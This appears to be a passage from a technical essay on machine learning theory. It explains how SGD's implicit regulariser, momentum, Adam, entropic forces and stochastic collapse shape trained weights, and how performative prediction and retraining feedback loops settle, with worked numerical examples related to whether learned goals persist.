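Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived the general formula in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021). Here $\omega$ denotes all the weights of a model, $\varepsilon$ the learning rate and $C$ the empirical risk. The training set is split into $m$ batches whose losses $\hat C_0,\dots,\hat C_{m-1}$ average to $C$, and SGD uses each batch once per epoch.

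The first step moves the weights by $-\varepsilon\nabla\hat C_0$. The second step uses the slope of $\hat C_1$ at the new position, which is approximately

$$\nabla\hat C_1(\omega_0-\varepsilon\nabla\hat C_0)\approx\nabla\hat C_1-\varepsilon\,\nabla^2\hat C_1\,\nabla\hat C_0.$$

Here $\nabla^2$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the change in the slope as the weights move. Every batch picks up a correction of this kind from every batch before it. After a full epoch the weights are at

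$$\omega_m=\omega_0-m\varepsilon\nabla C+\varepsilon^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2\hat C_j\,\nabla\hat C_k+O(m^3\varepsilon^3).$$

The term in $\varepsilon$ is the same for every order of the batches and equals one full-batch step with a learning rate of $m\varepsilon$. Only the term in $\varepsilon^2$ depends on the order.

To average over orders, pair each order with its reverse. For any two different batches, $j$ comes after $k$ in one of the pair and before it in the other. The average is therefore half the sum over all pairs of different batches, or half of what remains when the pairs of a batch with itself are taken out of the sum over all pairs:

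$$\frac{m^2}{2}\nabla^2C\,\nabla C-\frac12\sum_k\nabla^2\hat C_k\nabla\hat C_k=\frac{m^2}{4}\nabla\|\nabla C\|^2-\frac14\sum_k\nabla\|\nabla\hat C_k\|^2.$$

The two sides are equal because the slope of a squared gradient norm is twice the Hessian times the gradient.

The last step is to compare this with gradient flow, the smooth path of infinitely small steps. Flow on $C$ for a time $m\varepsilon$ also bends, since the slope changes along the way, and it ends at $\omega_0-m\varepsilon\nabla C+\frac{m^2\varepsilon^2}{4}\nabla\|\nabla C\|^2$. That accounts for everything in the average except the sum over single batches. To reproduce the sum as well, the flow needs one extra term in its loss:

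$$\tilde C(\omega)=C(\omega)+\frac{\varepsilon}{4m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\|\nabla\hat C_k(\omega)\|^2.$$

The extra term, called the *implicit regulariser*, comes from the pairs of a batch with itself. A finite step uses the batch's slope at the starting point for its whole length, whereas on a smooth path the slope keeps changing as the weights move.

### Step size and disagreement

Smith and colleagues split the regulariser into two parts:

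$$\tilde C=C+\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\|\nabla C\|^2}_{\text{step size}}+\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon}{4m}\sum_k\|\nabla\hat C_k-\nabla C\|^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

Full-batch gradient descent also has the step-size term because it takes finite steps. The disagreement term measures how much the gradients differ between batches. For a large dataset randomly divided into batches of size $B$, its average is about $\varepsilon/4B$ times the total variance of the single-example gradients. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size therefore leaves this average unchanged.

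Only the disagreement term can move a minimum of $C$, because the full gradient is zero there and so is the step-size term. In the two-batch example, the step-size term is $\frac{\varepsilon}{4}(2\omega+1)^2$, which, like $C$, is lowest at −0.5. The disagreement term is $\frac{\varepsilon}{4}(\omega+2)^2$, which is lowest at −2, where both batches have a slope of −3. It moves the minimum of the modified loss to −0.533.

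If the model can fit every example perfectly, every batch's gradient is zero at a perfect fit, so the regulariser is zero there too. Since the regulariser is never negative, the perfect fits are the global minima of both $C$ and $\tilde C$. If the steep batch's minimum had also been at 1, SGD would have settled at 1 whatever the order of the batches.

So minibatches move the best fit under much the same condition as a change in the data mix does, when the model is too limited to fit all the data. For the straight line fitted to an even mix of $x=1$ and $x=2$, with each point as its own batch and a learning rate of 0.05, the modified loss moves the best slope from 1.80 to 1.82. Cutting the share of data at $x=1$ from 50% to 47% would have the same effect. The model with a quadratic feature stays at $x^2$ in both cases.

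With the cubic feature, minibatches do not affect the free coefficient $c$, since no batch's gradient has a component in that direction. In networks where weights multiply one another, the regulariser can help determine which perfect fit training reaches, because it changes the path training takes, even though it is zero at the end of that path.

### How far the formula holds

The derivation drops terms of order $(m\varepsilon)^3$, so it assumes that $m\varepsilon$, the number of batches times the learning rate, is small. In the two-batch example, the modified loss predicts 98% of the true shift at a learning rate of 0.01, 82% at 0.1 and 56% at 0.3. In real training, $m\varepsilon$ is often much larger. Smith and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, with batches of 32. At their best learning rate, 1/64, $m\varepsilon$ is about 24.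 They call the assumption extreme and accept that higher-order terms may matter. The series behind the formula doesn't converge close to the learning rate at which training becomes unstable.

The formula also describes the mean over batch orders, and a single run can differ from that mean, as the runs with the two fixed orders in the table do. It assumes that each example appears exactly once per epoch, and it leaves out momentum, which most training uses.

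Despite this, the formula did well in experiments. Smith and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet image classifier for 6,400 epochs. A learning rate of 1/64 gave the best test accuracy, although one 16 times smaller fitted the training data best. They then used a small learning rate of 1/512 and added the regulariser to the loss explicitly, with an adjustable strength in place of $\varepsilon$. This raised test accuracy, and the best strength was again 1/64. With the explicit term, the same learning rate was best for both training and test accuracy.

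Another of their experiments separates the effect of the regulariser from that of random noise. They took $n$ small steps on each minibatch instead of one large one. To first order, this leaves the noise unchanged but shrinks the regulariser by a factor of $n$. Test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step to 88.8% with 16. For this model and dataset, the benefit seems to come from the bias of finite steps rather than from randomness. All these experiments measured accuracy on new photographs from the same source, not behaviour under distribution shift.

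Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, derived a modified loss for a particular sequence of batches. This removes the need to average over orders, but the loss then depends on the weights at the start of the sequence. For two steps, it includes a term that falls as the second batch's gradient aligns with the first batch's gradient at the starting weights. For longer sequences, the term likewise falls as each batch's gradient aligns with those of all earlier batches. This version suits data that arrive in a meaningful order, such as a stream that drifts over time, because the shuffled orders that an average would cover never occur. They left testing the term in deep networks to later work.

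### Momentum and Adam

*Momentum* adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to each new one, so steps in a consistent direction build up to $1/(1-\beta)$ times their usual length. Ghosh, Lyu and colleagues (2023) worked out how momentum changes the modified loss in *Implicit Regularization in Heavy-Ball Momentum Accelerated Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Even with the learning rate lowered to offset the longer steps, the step-size term is $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$ times as strong as without momentum, or 19 times for the common choice of $\beta=0.9$.

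For minibatch training, they estimate the overall increase at about $1/(1-\beta)$, or ten times. This figure doesn't seem to account for momentum also strengthening the force from the ordinary loss. With that included, their formula gives the disagreement term the same coefficient as in plain SGD, so momentum would mostly strengthen the term that leaves the minima of $C$ where they are.

A network with two weights that computes $f(x)=w_1w_2x$ and has one training example illustrates the effect. Every pair of weights with the right product fits the example perfectly. The squared gradient is proportional to $w_1^2+w_2^2$ times the loss, so the regulariser steers training towards pairs whose weights are similar in size. From the same starting point and at the same effective speed, runs with more momentum ended at pairs with a smaller $w_1^2+w_2^2$. All these pairs compute the same function,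 so the regulariser changed the weights here without changing the model's behaviour on any input. A change in weights is evidence of a change in goal only if it shows up in behaviour.

Most language models train with *Adam*, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's recent gradients have been. One setting, $\beta_1$, controls how long Adam remembers gradients, and another, $\beta_2$, how long it remembers their squares. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, found that these memories can reverse the sign of the regulariser. Without minibatch noise, the correction from memory is the slope of the summed absolute gradients multiplied by

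$$\frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}-\frac{\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}.$$

At the usual defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, the coefficient is $9-999=-990$. A negative coefficient rewards large gradients, so it favours *sharp* regions, where a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot.

Minibatch noise counteracts this effect. The balance depends on how the batch size compares with the *noise scale*, which is the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared size of the full gradient. With $\beta_1$ fixed at 0.9, Cattaneo and Shigida predict that raising $\beta_2$ favours flatter weights when the batch size is well below twice the noise scale, and sharper weights when it is well above. They trained a 280-million-parameter language model on about 25 billion tokens without repeating any, and the trend in sharpness reversed as predicted between batches of 64 and 1,024 sequences. Because the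 theory drops several terms, they use it only to predict the direction of the effect.

A developer who copies the optimiser settings from one project but changes the batch size may therefore change the implicit pressure on training, even though the written loss is the same. Whether this matters for persistence depends on how sharpness affects the model later. Cattaneo and Shigida cite recent findings that sharpness in pretraining is closely related to how much a model forgets in further training. Those findings are about lost abilities, but they suggest examining how a model responds to later updates as well as what it does when training ends.

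### Entropic forces

In physics, an *entropic force* comes from random motion rather than from a slope in energy. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain it with a valley whose floor is level but whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. Let $y$ be the position along the valley and $x$ the position across it, with loss $\frac12g(y)x^2$. At $x=0$ the loss is zero everywhere, so there is no reason to move along the valley. Noise keeps knocking $x$ off the floor, however, and wherever $x$ isn't zero the loss slopes towards smaller $g$. If $x$ settles quickly, its average square is $T/g(y)$, where $T$ is the strength of the noise, and the average push along the valley is proportional to

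$$-T\,\frac{g'(y)}{g(y)}.$$

It points towards the wider part of the valley and is zero when there is no noise. In SGD, $T$ is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this force in image classifiers. Independently trained networks are often connected by paths through weight space along which the loss stays low, yet ordinary training doesn't move along these paths. They found that the loss surface curves more sharply in the middle of the paths than at the ends. When they placed a model partway along a path and restricted SGD to the path, it drifted back to the nearer end, even where that meant a slightly higher loss. It returned faster with smaller batches and with larger learning rates, as the theory predicts.

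This seems to be evidence that a trained model resists change under further noisy training, but two features of the experiment weaken it. First, the experimenters had to project every update back onto the path, because SGD otherwise left it in other directions. Second, the training data stayed the same throughout, and new data would change the loss surface and with it the low-loss path.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, treat the modified loss as an energy plus an entropy, and the slope of the regulariser as an entropic force. Their main result is about *symmetries*, changes to the weights that leave the loss unchanged. For example, in a network with the common ReLU activation, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the output for any input. The loss stays the same, but the gradients change in size, so the regulariser changes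 too. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the regulariser breaks almost every continuous symmetry of this kind. Without weight decay, a separate penalty on large weights, the average squared gradient is the same in every layer at any local minimum of the modified loss.

In the two-weight network, this balance means that $w_1$ and $w_2$ are equal in size, which agrees with the result from momentum. The force again selects among weights that compute the same function. Ziyin and colleagues also argue that it explains why different networks represent their data in similar ways. If so, it should reduce some of the differences between random seeds.

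The comparison with temperature has limits. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) notes that SGD noise generally differs between directions and depends on the current weights and data, so a trained network need not resemble a physical system at equilibrium. Flatness is also an unreliable measure, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make the same function appear arbitrarily flat or sharp.

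### Stochastic collapse

Gradient noise can also make a network effectively smaller. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from sets of weight values that SGD can never leave once it has entered them. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, and its activation function maps zero to zero, then their gradients are also zero and the weights stay at zero. If two neurons in the same layer have identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. In both cases the network behaves like one with fewer neurons.

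Noise can pull SGD into such a set even when the average loss pushes it away. Suppose that near zero one batch has the loss $-3\theta^2$ in some weight $\theta$ and another has $2\theta^2$. The average is $-\frac12\theta^2$, which has a maximum at zero, so a full-batch step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves $\theta$ away from zero by multiplying it by 1.1. Minibatch steps multiply it by 1.6 on one batch and by 0.6 on the other. Since $1.6\times0.6=0.96$, each epoch shrinks $\theta$ by 4% in either order, and it decays to zero. The modified loss has a minimum at zero, because the regulariser adds $0.65\theta^2$ to the average loss, for a total of $0.15\theta^2$.

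If SGD drew the batches independently, the mean of $\theta$ would still grow by 10% a step, because $\theta$ would become enormous in a few runs. In a typical run, it would shrink by about 2% a step, so here the mean path is a poor guide to the model you are likely to get.

Chen and colleagues give the general condition in one dimension. The set at zero attracts SGD if

$$L''(0)+\tfrac12D''(0)>0,$$

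where $L$ is the loss and $D$ measures the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Stronger noise can thus overcome a steeper hilltop. They found vanished and duplicate neurons in trained deep networks, and argue that the effect helps to explain why a long early period at a high learning rate improves generalisation.

Among the effects in this line of work, stochastic collapse has the clearest potential to change what a network computes, because it can remove neurons that the training loss favours keeping. It might explain how unused goals could wither during training, as some claim, but whether a neuron collapses depends on curvature and noise, not on whether anything uses it. A goal could also be spread over many neurons, so losing a few might not affect it.

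### Is a small gradient the true objective?

The size of the gradient can look like gradient descent's true objective, because gradient descent takes steps in proportion to that size and stops only where the gradient is zero. Two runs from different starting points may end at a good minimum and a poor one. Both bring the gradient to zero, so by this measure they do equally well, and their losses differ because a small gradient matches what the developer wanted better in one run than in the other. On this view, adding neurons makes a zero gradient more likely to come with a low loss, but doesn't make gradient descent any better at reaching a zero gradient.

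An objection is that many other functions also have their minima exactly where gradient descent stops, so the stopping points can't identify one true objective. It would be more accurate to call them stable equilibria. Where an optimiser ends up after unlimited training is also a weak test of it. A random search that makes larger jumps when the loss is high could eventually pass that test for almost any loss function, but people don't use it because it is so slow in the short run.

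A more serious problem is that gradient descent often makes the gradient larger. Along gradient flow,

$$\frac{d}{dt}C=-\|\nabla C\|^2,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\|\nabla C\|^2=-2\,\nabla C^{\top}\nabla^2C\,\nabla C.$$

The loss can only fall, but the gradient grows wherever the loss curves downwards in the gradient's direction. For example, if the loss is $\cos\omega$ and a run starts near the top at $\omega=0.1$, the size of the slope is about 0.1 at first, grows to 1 halfway down, and then shrinks to zero at the bottom.

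Training does reduce gradient size, as proposed, but gradient size enters the modified loss as a correction with the small coefficient $\varepsilon/4$. This correction describes the training process, not the goal of the finished network.

### Does minibatch noise matter in practice?

One of the two main pieces of evidence against giving minibatches a large role comes from Geiping and colleagues, who showed that full-batch gradient descent can generalise as well as SGD, so random batches aren't necessary for good generalisation. As Chen and colleagues describe the result, however, the full-batch training included an explicit regulariser that penalised gradient size. Since training with this regulariser matched SGD's performance, the result supports the idea that the regulariser is what matters, and counts only against the idea that the randomness itself is essential.

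Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, make a stronger case, at least for training that uses each example once. They trained two image classifiers and GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter language model, with different batch sizes, and compared the runs after equal numbers of steps. When they repeated a small dataset over many epochs, large batches did better at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower loss on new data. When they used each example only once, large batches did better at every point. One of the image tests only approximated this second condition, by making ten passes through the same photographs with alterations.

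This alone does not rule out that noise leads to a different and worse kind of model. To check, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64, then switched to 512 after 60% of training. The loss soon dropped and followed a time-shifted version of the curve of a model that had used batches of 512 from the start. After the switch, the small-batch model's predictions on test data differed from a large-batch model's about as much as the predictions of two large-batch models with different random seeds differed from each other. They conclude that SGD with fresh data takes noisy steps along the path of full-batch gradient descent, which they call the *golden path*.

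They contrast this result with that of Smith and colleagues, whose analysis covers a single epoch, but the two are easier to reconcile than that suggests. The disagreement term comes from averaging over pairs of different batches in a fixed training set. If each batch is an independent draw from the population, the average of $\nabla^2\hat C_j\nabla\hat C_k$ is the average Hessian times the average gradient. Noise then adds nothing to the mean path over an epoch at order $\varepsilon^2$, and only the step-size term remains. In the two-batch example, independent draws leave the mean at exactly −0.5. Vyas and colleagues prove a similar result for any quadratic loss with constant Gaussian noise. On less regular loss surfaces, noise can still cause drift over longer periods, as entropic forces do, but in their experiments the effect was too small to separate the models' predictions.

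Wang, Vaysse and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*, tested the regulariser in networks that classify the nodes of a graph. They split a large graph of products into random batches and either updated the weights after each batch or combined the batches into one update. According to the theory, combining them removes the disagreement term. With plain SGD, accuracy was 77.7% with separate updates and 70.9% with combined ones. With Adam, the figures were 83.2% and 83.0%. They attribute the difference under SGD to the regulariser, but separate updates also give the network many more steps per epoch, which Adam may have needed less.

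The evidence suggests that the disagreement term matters most when a model trains on the same examples repeatedly. Large language models train on most of their pretraining data about once, with exceptions such as GPT-3's repeated passes through Wikipedia. Cattaneo and Shigida note that later stages of training often repeat their data, and that a shortage of good text is making repetition more useful in pretraining too. Fine-tuning is one of these later stages, and developers do much of the shaping of a model's conduct there. The golden-path result is therefore least reassuring about fine-tuning, which is the stage that matters most for the model's goals.

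### From the regulariser to a change of goal

These studies measure loss, accuracy, sharpness, the weights or the distance between predictions, but not learned goals. Vyas and colleagues come closest because they compare whole functions, but they do so only on test data from the training distribution, where models with different goals can give the same outputs. They also use the difference between random seeds as their baseline. If seeds can produce different goals, this comparison could miss a batch-size effect of the same kind.

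The formula can be applied to the maze agent. Suppose a small fraction $q$ of the training mazes have blue doors, and that the agent goes to red things. It does well in the ordinary mazes, where its gradients are close to zero, and badly in the blue-door mazes, where they have a large size $G$. If these large gradients all point the same way, the average squared gradient of single examples is $qG^2$. For an agent that reliably goes to doors, this average is close to zero. With batches of one maze, the regulariser therefore adds about $\frac{\varepsilon}{4}qG^2$ to the red-seeker's modified loss and almost nothing to the door-seeker's, so it favours the intended goal, as the loss itself does. At $q=0$ both agents fit every maze, so the regulariser is zero for both and can affect the outcome only through the path that training takes.

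The effect would reverse if the blue-door mazes were mislabelled. A door-seeker would then have the large gradients, and the regulariser would add to the pressure to fit the errors. The regulariser favours weights at which the training examples produce small gradients, and those weights match the goal developers intend only if the training data do.

The regulariser could also affect whether a learned goal persists under further training, without changing the goal itself. In the two-weight network, the weight pairs (2, 2) and (1, 4) both compute $4x$. If the network is then trained on data that require a different function, gradient flow changes the product $w_1w_2$ at a rate proportional to $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is initially 8 for the balanced pair and 17 for the other. The unbalanced network therefore starts to change about twice as fast, although the two behave identically before the new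 training. An experiment on goals would therefore need to vary the batch size while holding the data and the number of steps fixed, test the models on mazes that separate the two goals, then train them further and test them again.

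## When a deployed model changes the data it is retrained on

So far we have assumed that the source of the training data does not depend on the model. Once a model is in use, it often does. If a navigation app predicts that a side road will be quick, drivers take it and it becomes congested. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it puts the video at the top of the page, where the visitor is more likely to click on it. A developer who then retrains on the new data is partly fitting the old model's influence. *Performative prediction* is the theory of this feedback loop.

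### Stable and optimal models

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the loop with a *distribution map* $\mathcal D$. For each setting of the weights $\theta$, $\mathcal D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that appears after the developer deploys that model. Write $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\phi))$ for the average loss of model $\theta$ on the data that deploying model $\phi$ produces. *Repeated risk minimisation* is an idealised form of periodic retraining, in which the developer finds the best model for the current data, deploys it, and repeats:

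$$\theta_{k+1}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta_k)).$$

A model is *performatively stable* if this procedure returns the same model, so $\theta_{PS}$ minimises $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta_{PS}))$. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces, so $\theta_{PO}$ minimises the *performative risk* $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta))$.

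These can be different models. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan from a single feature $x$, which is 1 or −1. To fill in numbers, suppose the bank deploys $f(x)=\frac12+\theta x$ and the true probability of repayment is then $\frac12+(0.2+0.25\,\theta)x$. The term $0.25\,\theta$ is the model's influence, which could arise because the bank charges higher interest to people it rates as risky, making them more likely to default.

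| Model | Predicted repayment ($x=1$, $x=-1$) | Actual repayment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before any deployment, $\theta=0.2$ | 70%, 30% | 75%, 25% | 0.190 |
| Stable, $\theta=0.267$ | 76.7%, 23.3% | 76.7%, 23.3% | 0.179 |
| Optimal, $\theta=0.4$ | 90%, 10% | 80%, 20% | 0.170 |

The stable model's probabilities are exactly right, and the optimal model's are wrong by ten percentage points. The optimal model still has the lower loss, because its extreme predictions push applicants towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

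Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two effects with an identity. If $\phi$ is the model now in use, the performative risk of a replacement $\theta$ is

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\phi))}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}.$$

*Learning* means fitting people as they are, and *steering* means changing them in ways that lower the loss. When the bank replaces the stable model with the optimal one, the learning term rises from 0.179 to 0.197, but steering lowers the loss by 0.027. A bank could steer applicants much more if it published one model and used another. If applicants responded to a published model with $\theta=1$, repayment rates would become 95% and 5%, and a hidden model that predicted those rates would have a loss of only 0.048. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove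 more generally that an institution can gain from this kind of deception.

A developer can check for stability by retraining on current data and seeing whether the model changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking for optimality is much harder, because optimality depends on the data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces give no reason to doubt it, even if a better model exists.

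### When retraining settles down

The classical result says that retraining converges if the model's influence on the data is small compared with the curvature of the loss. It uses three quantities:

- $L$ is the furthest that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the weights.
- $G$ is the most that the gradient of the loss can change per unit of change in the data.
- $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss, meaning that its slope rises by at least $\gamma$ for each unit that the weights move.

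Suppose two deployed models are a distance $r$ apart. Their data differ by at most $Lr$, so the gradients computed on those data differ by at most $GLr$. Since the slope rises by at least $\gamma$ per unit, the two minima are at most $GLr/\gamma$ apart. If $\rho=LG/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining therefore brings any two models closer together, and

$$\|\theta_k-\theta_{PS}\|\le\rho^k\,\|\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\|.$$

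For the bank, $\rho$ is 0.25. Retraining from $\theta=0$ gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and so on towards 0.267. SGD also converges when $\rho<1$, even if the developer redeploys after every example, provided the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The noise matters more than usual here because each random example affects which data arrive next.

Under this condition there is only one stable model, and retraining reaches it from any starting point. The loss and the population's response determine that model, so nothing specific to the original model persists. But the condition is hard to meet, because the losses of neural networks are not convex in their weights and people's responses may not be smooth. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls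 below a cutoff. In Wisconsin, graduation rates jump at the cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can change the outcome a lot.

### Stable signals

The classical condition also leaves out models with a strong influence, such as a recommender whose ranking largely determines what people watch. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, published in July, covers this case by making an assumption about how the influence works. After the developer deploys a model $f_t$, the average outcome for an input $x$ is

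$$\alpha f^*(x)+\beta f_t(x).$$

Here $f^*$ is the *stable signal*, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. If the outcome is how long visitors watch a video, $f^*$ might be the video's quality. The number $\alpha>0$ is the strength of the signal, and $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback from the model's own predictions.

Suppose the developer retrains with squared error plus a penalty $\delta f(x)^2$ on large predictions. For one input, write $a$ for the new prediction and $m=\alpha f^*+\beta f_t$ for the average outcome. The average squared error is $(a-m)^2$ plus the variance of the outcome, which $a$ does not affect, so the developer minimises $(a-m)^2+\delta a^2$. Setting the slope $2(a-m)+2\delta a$ to zero gives $a=m/(1+\delta)$, or

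$$f_{t+1}=\frac{\alpha f^*+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

Putting $f_{t+1}=f_t$ gives the fixed point $\frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}f^*$. The distance from it is multiplied by $\beta/(1+\delta)$ each round, so retraining converges only if $|\beta|<1+\delta$.

The table follows one video with $f^*=1$ and $\alpha=0.2$ through ten rounds of retraining, from two different starting predictions.

| Feedback $\beta$ | Penalty $\delta$ | After 10 rounds, from 0 | After 10 rounds, from 10 | Settles at |
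|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.30 | 4.79 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 22.7 | 599 | diverges |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.4 |

With $\beta=1.5$ and no penalty, each increase in the prediction raises watch time by 1.5 times that amount, so the next model predicts a still higher value. A penalty with $\delta=1$ halves every update, which stops the growth. Such penalties normally help a model generalise, but here the penalty controls the feedback.

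In both cases that converge, retraining preserves the signal's direction, meaning the relative sizes of the predictions, but not its scale or the starting model. The same video ends at 2 in one case and 0.4 in the other. A second video with $f^*=0.5$ would settle at 1 and 0.2 respectively, always half the value for the better video, so a ranking by quality survives even when the feedback is much stronger than the signal.

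The penalised model predicts watch time inaccurately. It settles at 0.4, while actual watch time settles at $0.2+1.5\times0.4=0.8$. Hardt shows that a developer can recover the unpenalised stable point from any three successive models. If the predictions for the first video go 0, 0.2, 0.5, the ratio of the two changes is 1.5, which is $\beta$, and the developer can then calculate the stable point. However, using that point for ranking would be a mistake when $\beta$ is above 1, because the formula $\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}f^*$ then gives self-consistent predictions in the wrong order, with −0.4 for the better video and −0.2 for the worse one.

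When only the ranking matters, the developer can rescale the model to a fixed overall size after each round instead of choosing a penalty. Hardt proves that, for any positive feedback, each round then multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the model and the stable signal by at most $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, unless the model starts exactly opposite to the signal. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=1.5$, a model that starts at right angles to the signal comes within 10 degrees of it in at most 20 rounds.

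### What the stable-signal result assumes

The most fragile assumption is that feedback is equally strong for every input. If $\beta$ varies, each input settles at its own multiple of the signal. Suppose there is no penalty, and the better video has a signal of 0.2 and feedback of 0.5, while the worse one has a signal of 0.1 and feedback of 0.9. They settle at $0.2/0.5=0.4$ and $0.1/0.1=1$, so the worse video ranks higher. Feedback could easily vary like this on a real site, for example if some kinds of video depend more on their position on the page.

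Hardt also assumes that deployment never removes any kind of input from the data. Changing how often each kind appears makes no difference to a flexible enough model, as with reweighting a fixed dataset, but a site that stops showing some kind of video gets no new data about it. The basic result assumes unlimited data and exact minimisation in every round. For linear models, Hardt extends it to SGD with one example per deployment. With a constant step size, the weights settle only to within an error that grows with the step size.

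Other assumptions can be relaxed. The response can be nonlinear if the loss matches it, as when the feedback acts on the log-odds of a click and the developer trains with the usual classification loss. The signal and the feedback can also change over time. If the penalty keeps the feedback under control in every round, the influence of the starting point still fades with retraining, but the model may keep changing with the signal and feedback instead of settling.

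For learned goals, it matters more that $f^*$ is whatever part of the outcome the model doesn't influence, which need not be what the developer wanted. If visitors watch gory videos for longer wherever the site puts them, that is part of the stable signal, and retraining will preserve it as faithfully as it preserves quality. The result is evidence that repeated retraining can keep a system moving in a consistent direction, but the outcome the developer measures determines that direction.

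Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. If a fraction $\lambda$ of each round's data comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text, the difference between the model's next-word probabilities and those of the human text is multiplied by $\lambda$ each round. With 10% fresh text, 35% of the original difference remains after ten rounds. The difference shrinks much more slowly if developers keep all the old data, including the initial model's output. If the initial pool and each round's addition are the same size, and 10% of each addition is human text, 81% of the difference remains after ten rounds. These figures again assume unlimited data, so they don't capture the loss of rare kinds of text that can occur when models are repeatedly trained on finite samples of generated text.

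### Mixtures of models

Some populations respond to deployed models in ways that leave no stable model. For example, suppose a model is a single number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the outcome is 1 if $\theta\le\frac12$ and 0 otherwise, and the loss is squared error. Deploying 0 makes the outcome 1, so retraining produces the model 1. Deploying that model makes the outcome 0, so retraining returns to 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

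Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the developer deploy a mixture, which picks a model at random for each use. A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. Their theorem makes no assumption about how deployment changes the data. Suppose a developer deploys $T$ models in turn and collects one example after each. The *regret* is the total loss of those models minus the total loss of the single model that does best on the same $T$ examples. An equal mixture of the $T$ models is stable to within $\mathrm{Regret}/T$.

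The proof starts from the definition of regret, which puts the models' average loss on the examples within $\mathrm{Regret}/T$ of the best single model's. Each example is a fair draw from the data that its own model produced, so the differences between the examples and the true averages cancel out in expectation. Many standard algorithms guarantee that regret grows more slowly than $T$ even against an adversary, so the guarantee also holds when the population reacts to the model. For convex losses with bounded gradients, the mixture's instability under gradient descent falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. In the alternating example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest is enough for the models to converge. Starting from 0, they go 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 1/2, which is also the performatively optimal value.

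Deploying many models is expensive, and a large platform might manage only a few dozen new versions a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, September 2026) gives a method that needs roughly $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ deployments to get within $\epsilon$ of stability, where $d$ is the number of weights. With earlier methods, the number grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$. The paper also proves that when $\rho\le1$, averaging the weights of the models in such a mixture gives a single stable model, so the mixture is needed only when the influence is strong or abrupt.

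These results are hard to apply to large neural networks. A network with a billion weights would need more than a billion deployments with the new method, and the guarantees assume a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo show that convexity is essential by giving a nonconvex example in which every mixture misses stability by at least 1/4. Stability also does not guarantee low performative risk, since in some constructed cases the stable solution has the highest risk of all.

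### How an incentive to change users can stay hidden

In the bank example, the stable model could lower its loss by steering, but retraining never moves it in that direction. The reason is that the slope of the performative risk has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta))=\underbrace{\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\phi))\Big|_{\phi=\theta}}_{\text{used in retraining}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial}{\partial\phi}\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\phi))\Big|_{\phi=\theta}}_{\text{left out}}.$$

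At the stable model, the part of the gradient that retraining uses is zero and the part it leaves out is −0.133, so a higher $\theta$ would reduce the loss. A developer could find this out by deploying slightly different models to separate groups of applicants and keeping whichever had the lowest loss on its own group. The written loss would still be squared error, but the effective objective would change from the risk on current data to the performative risk.

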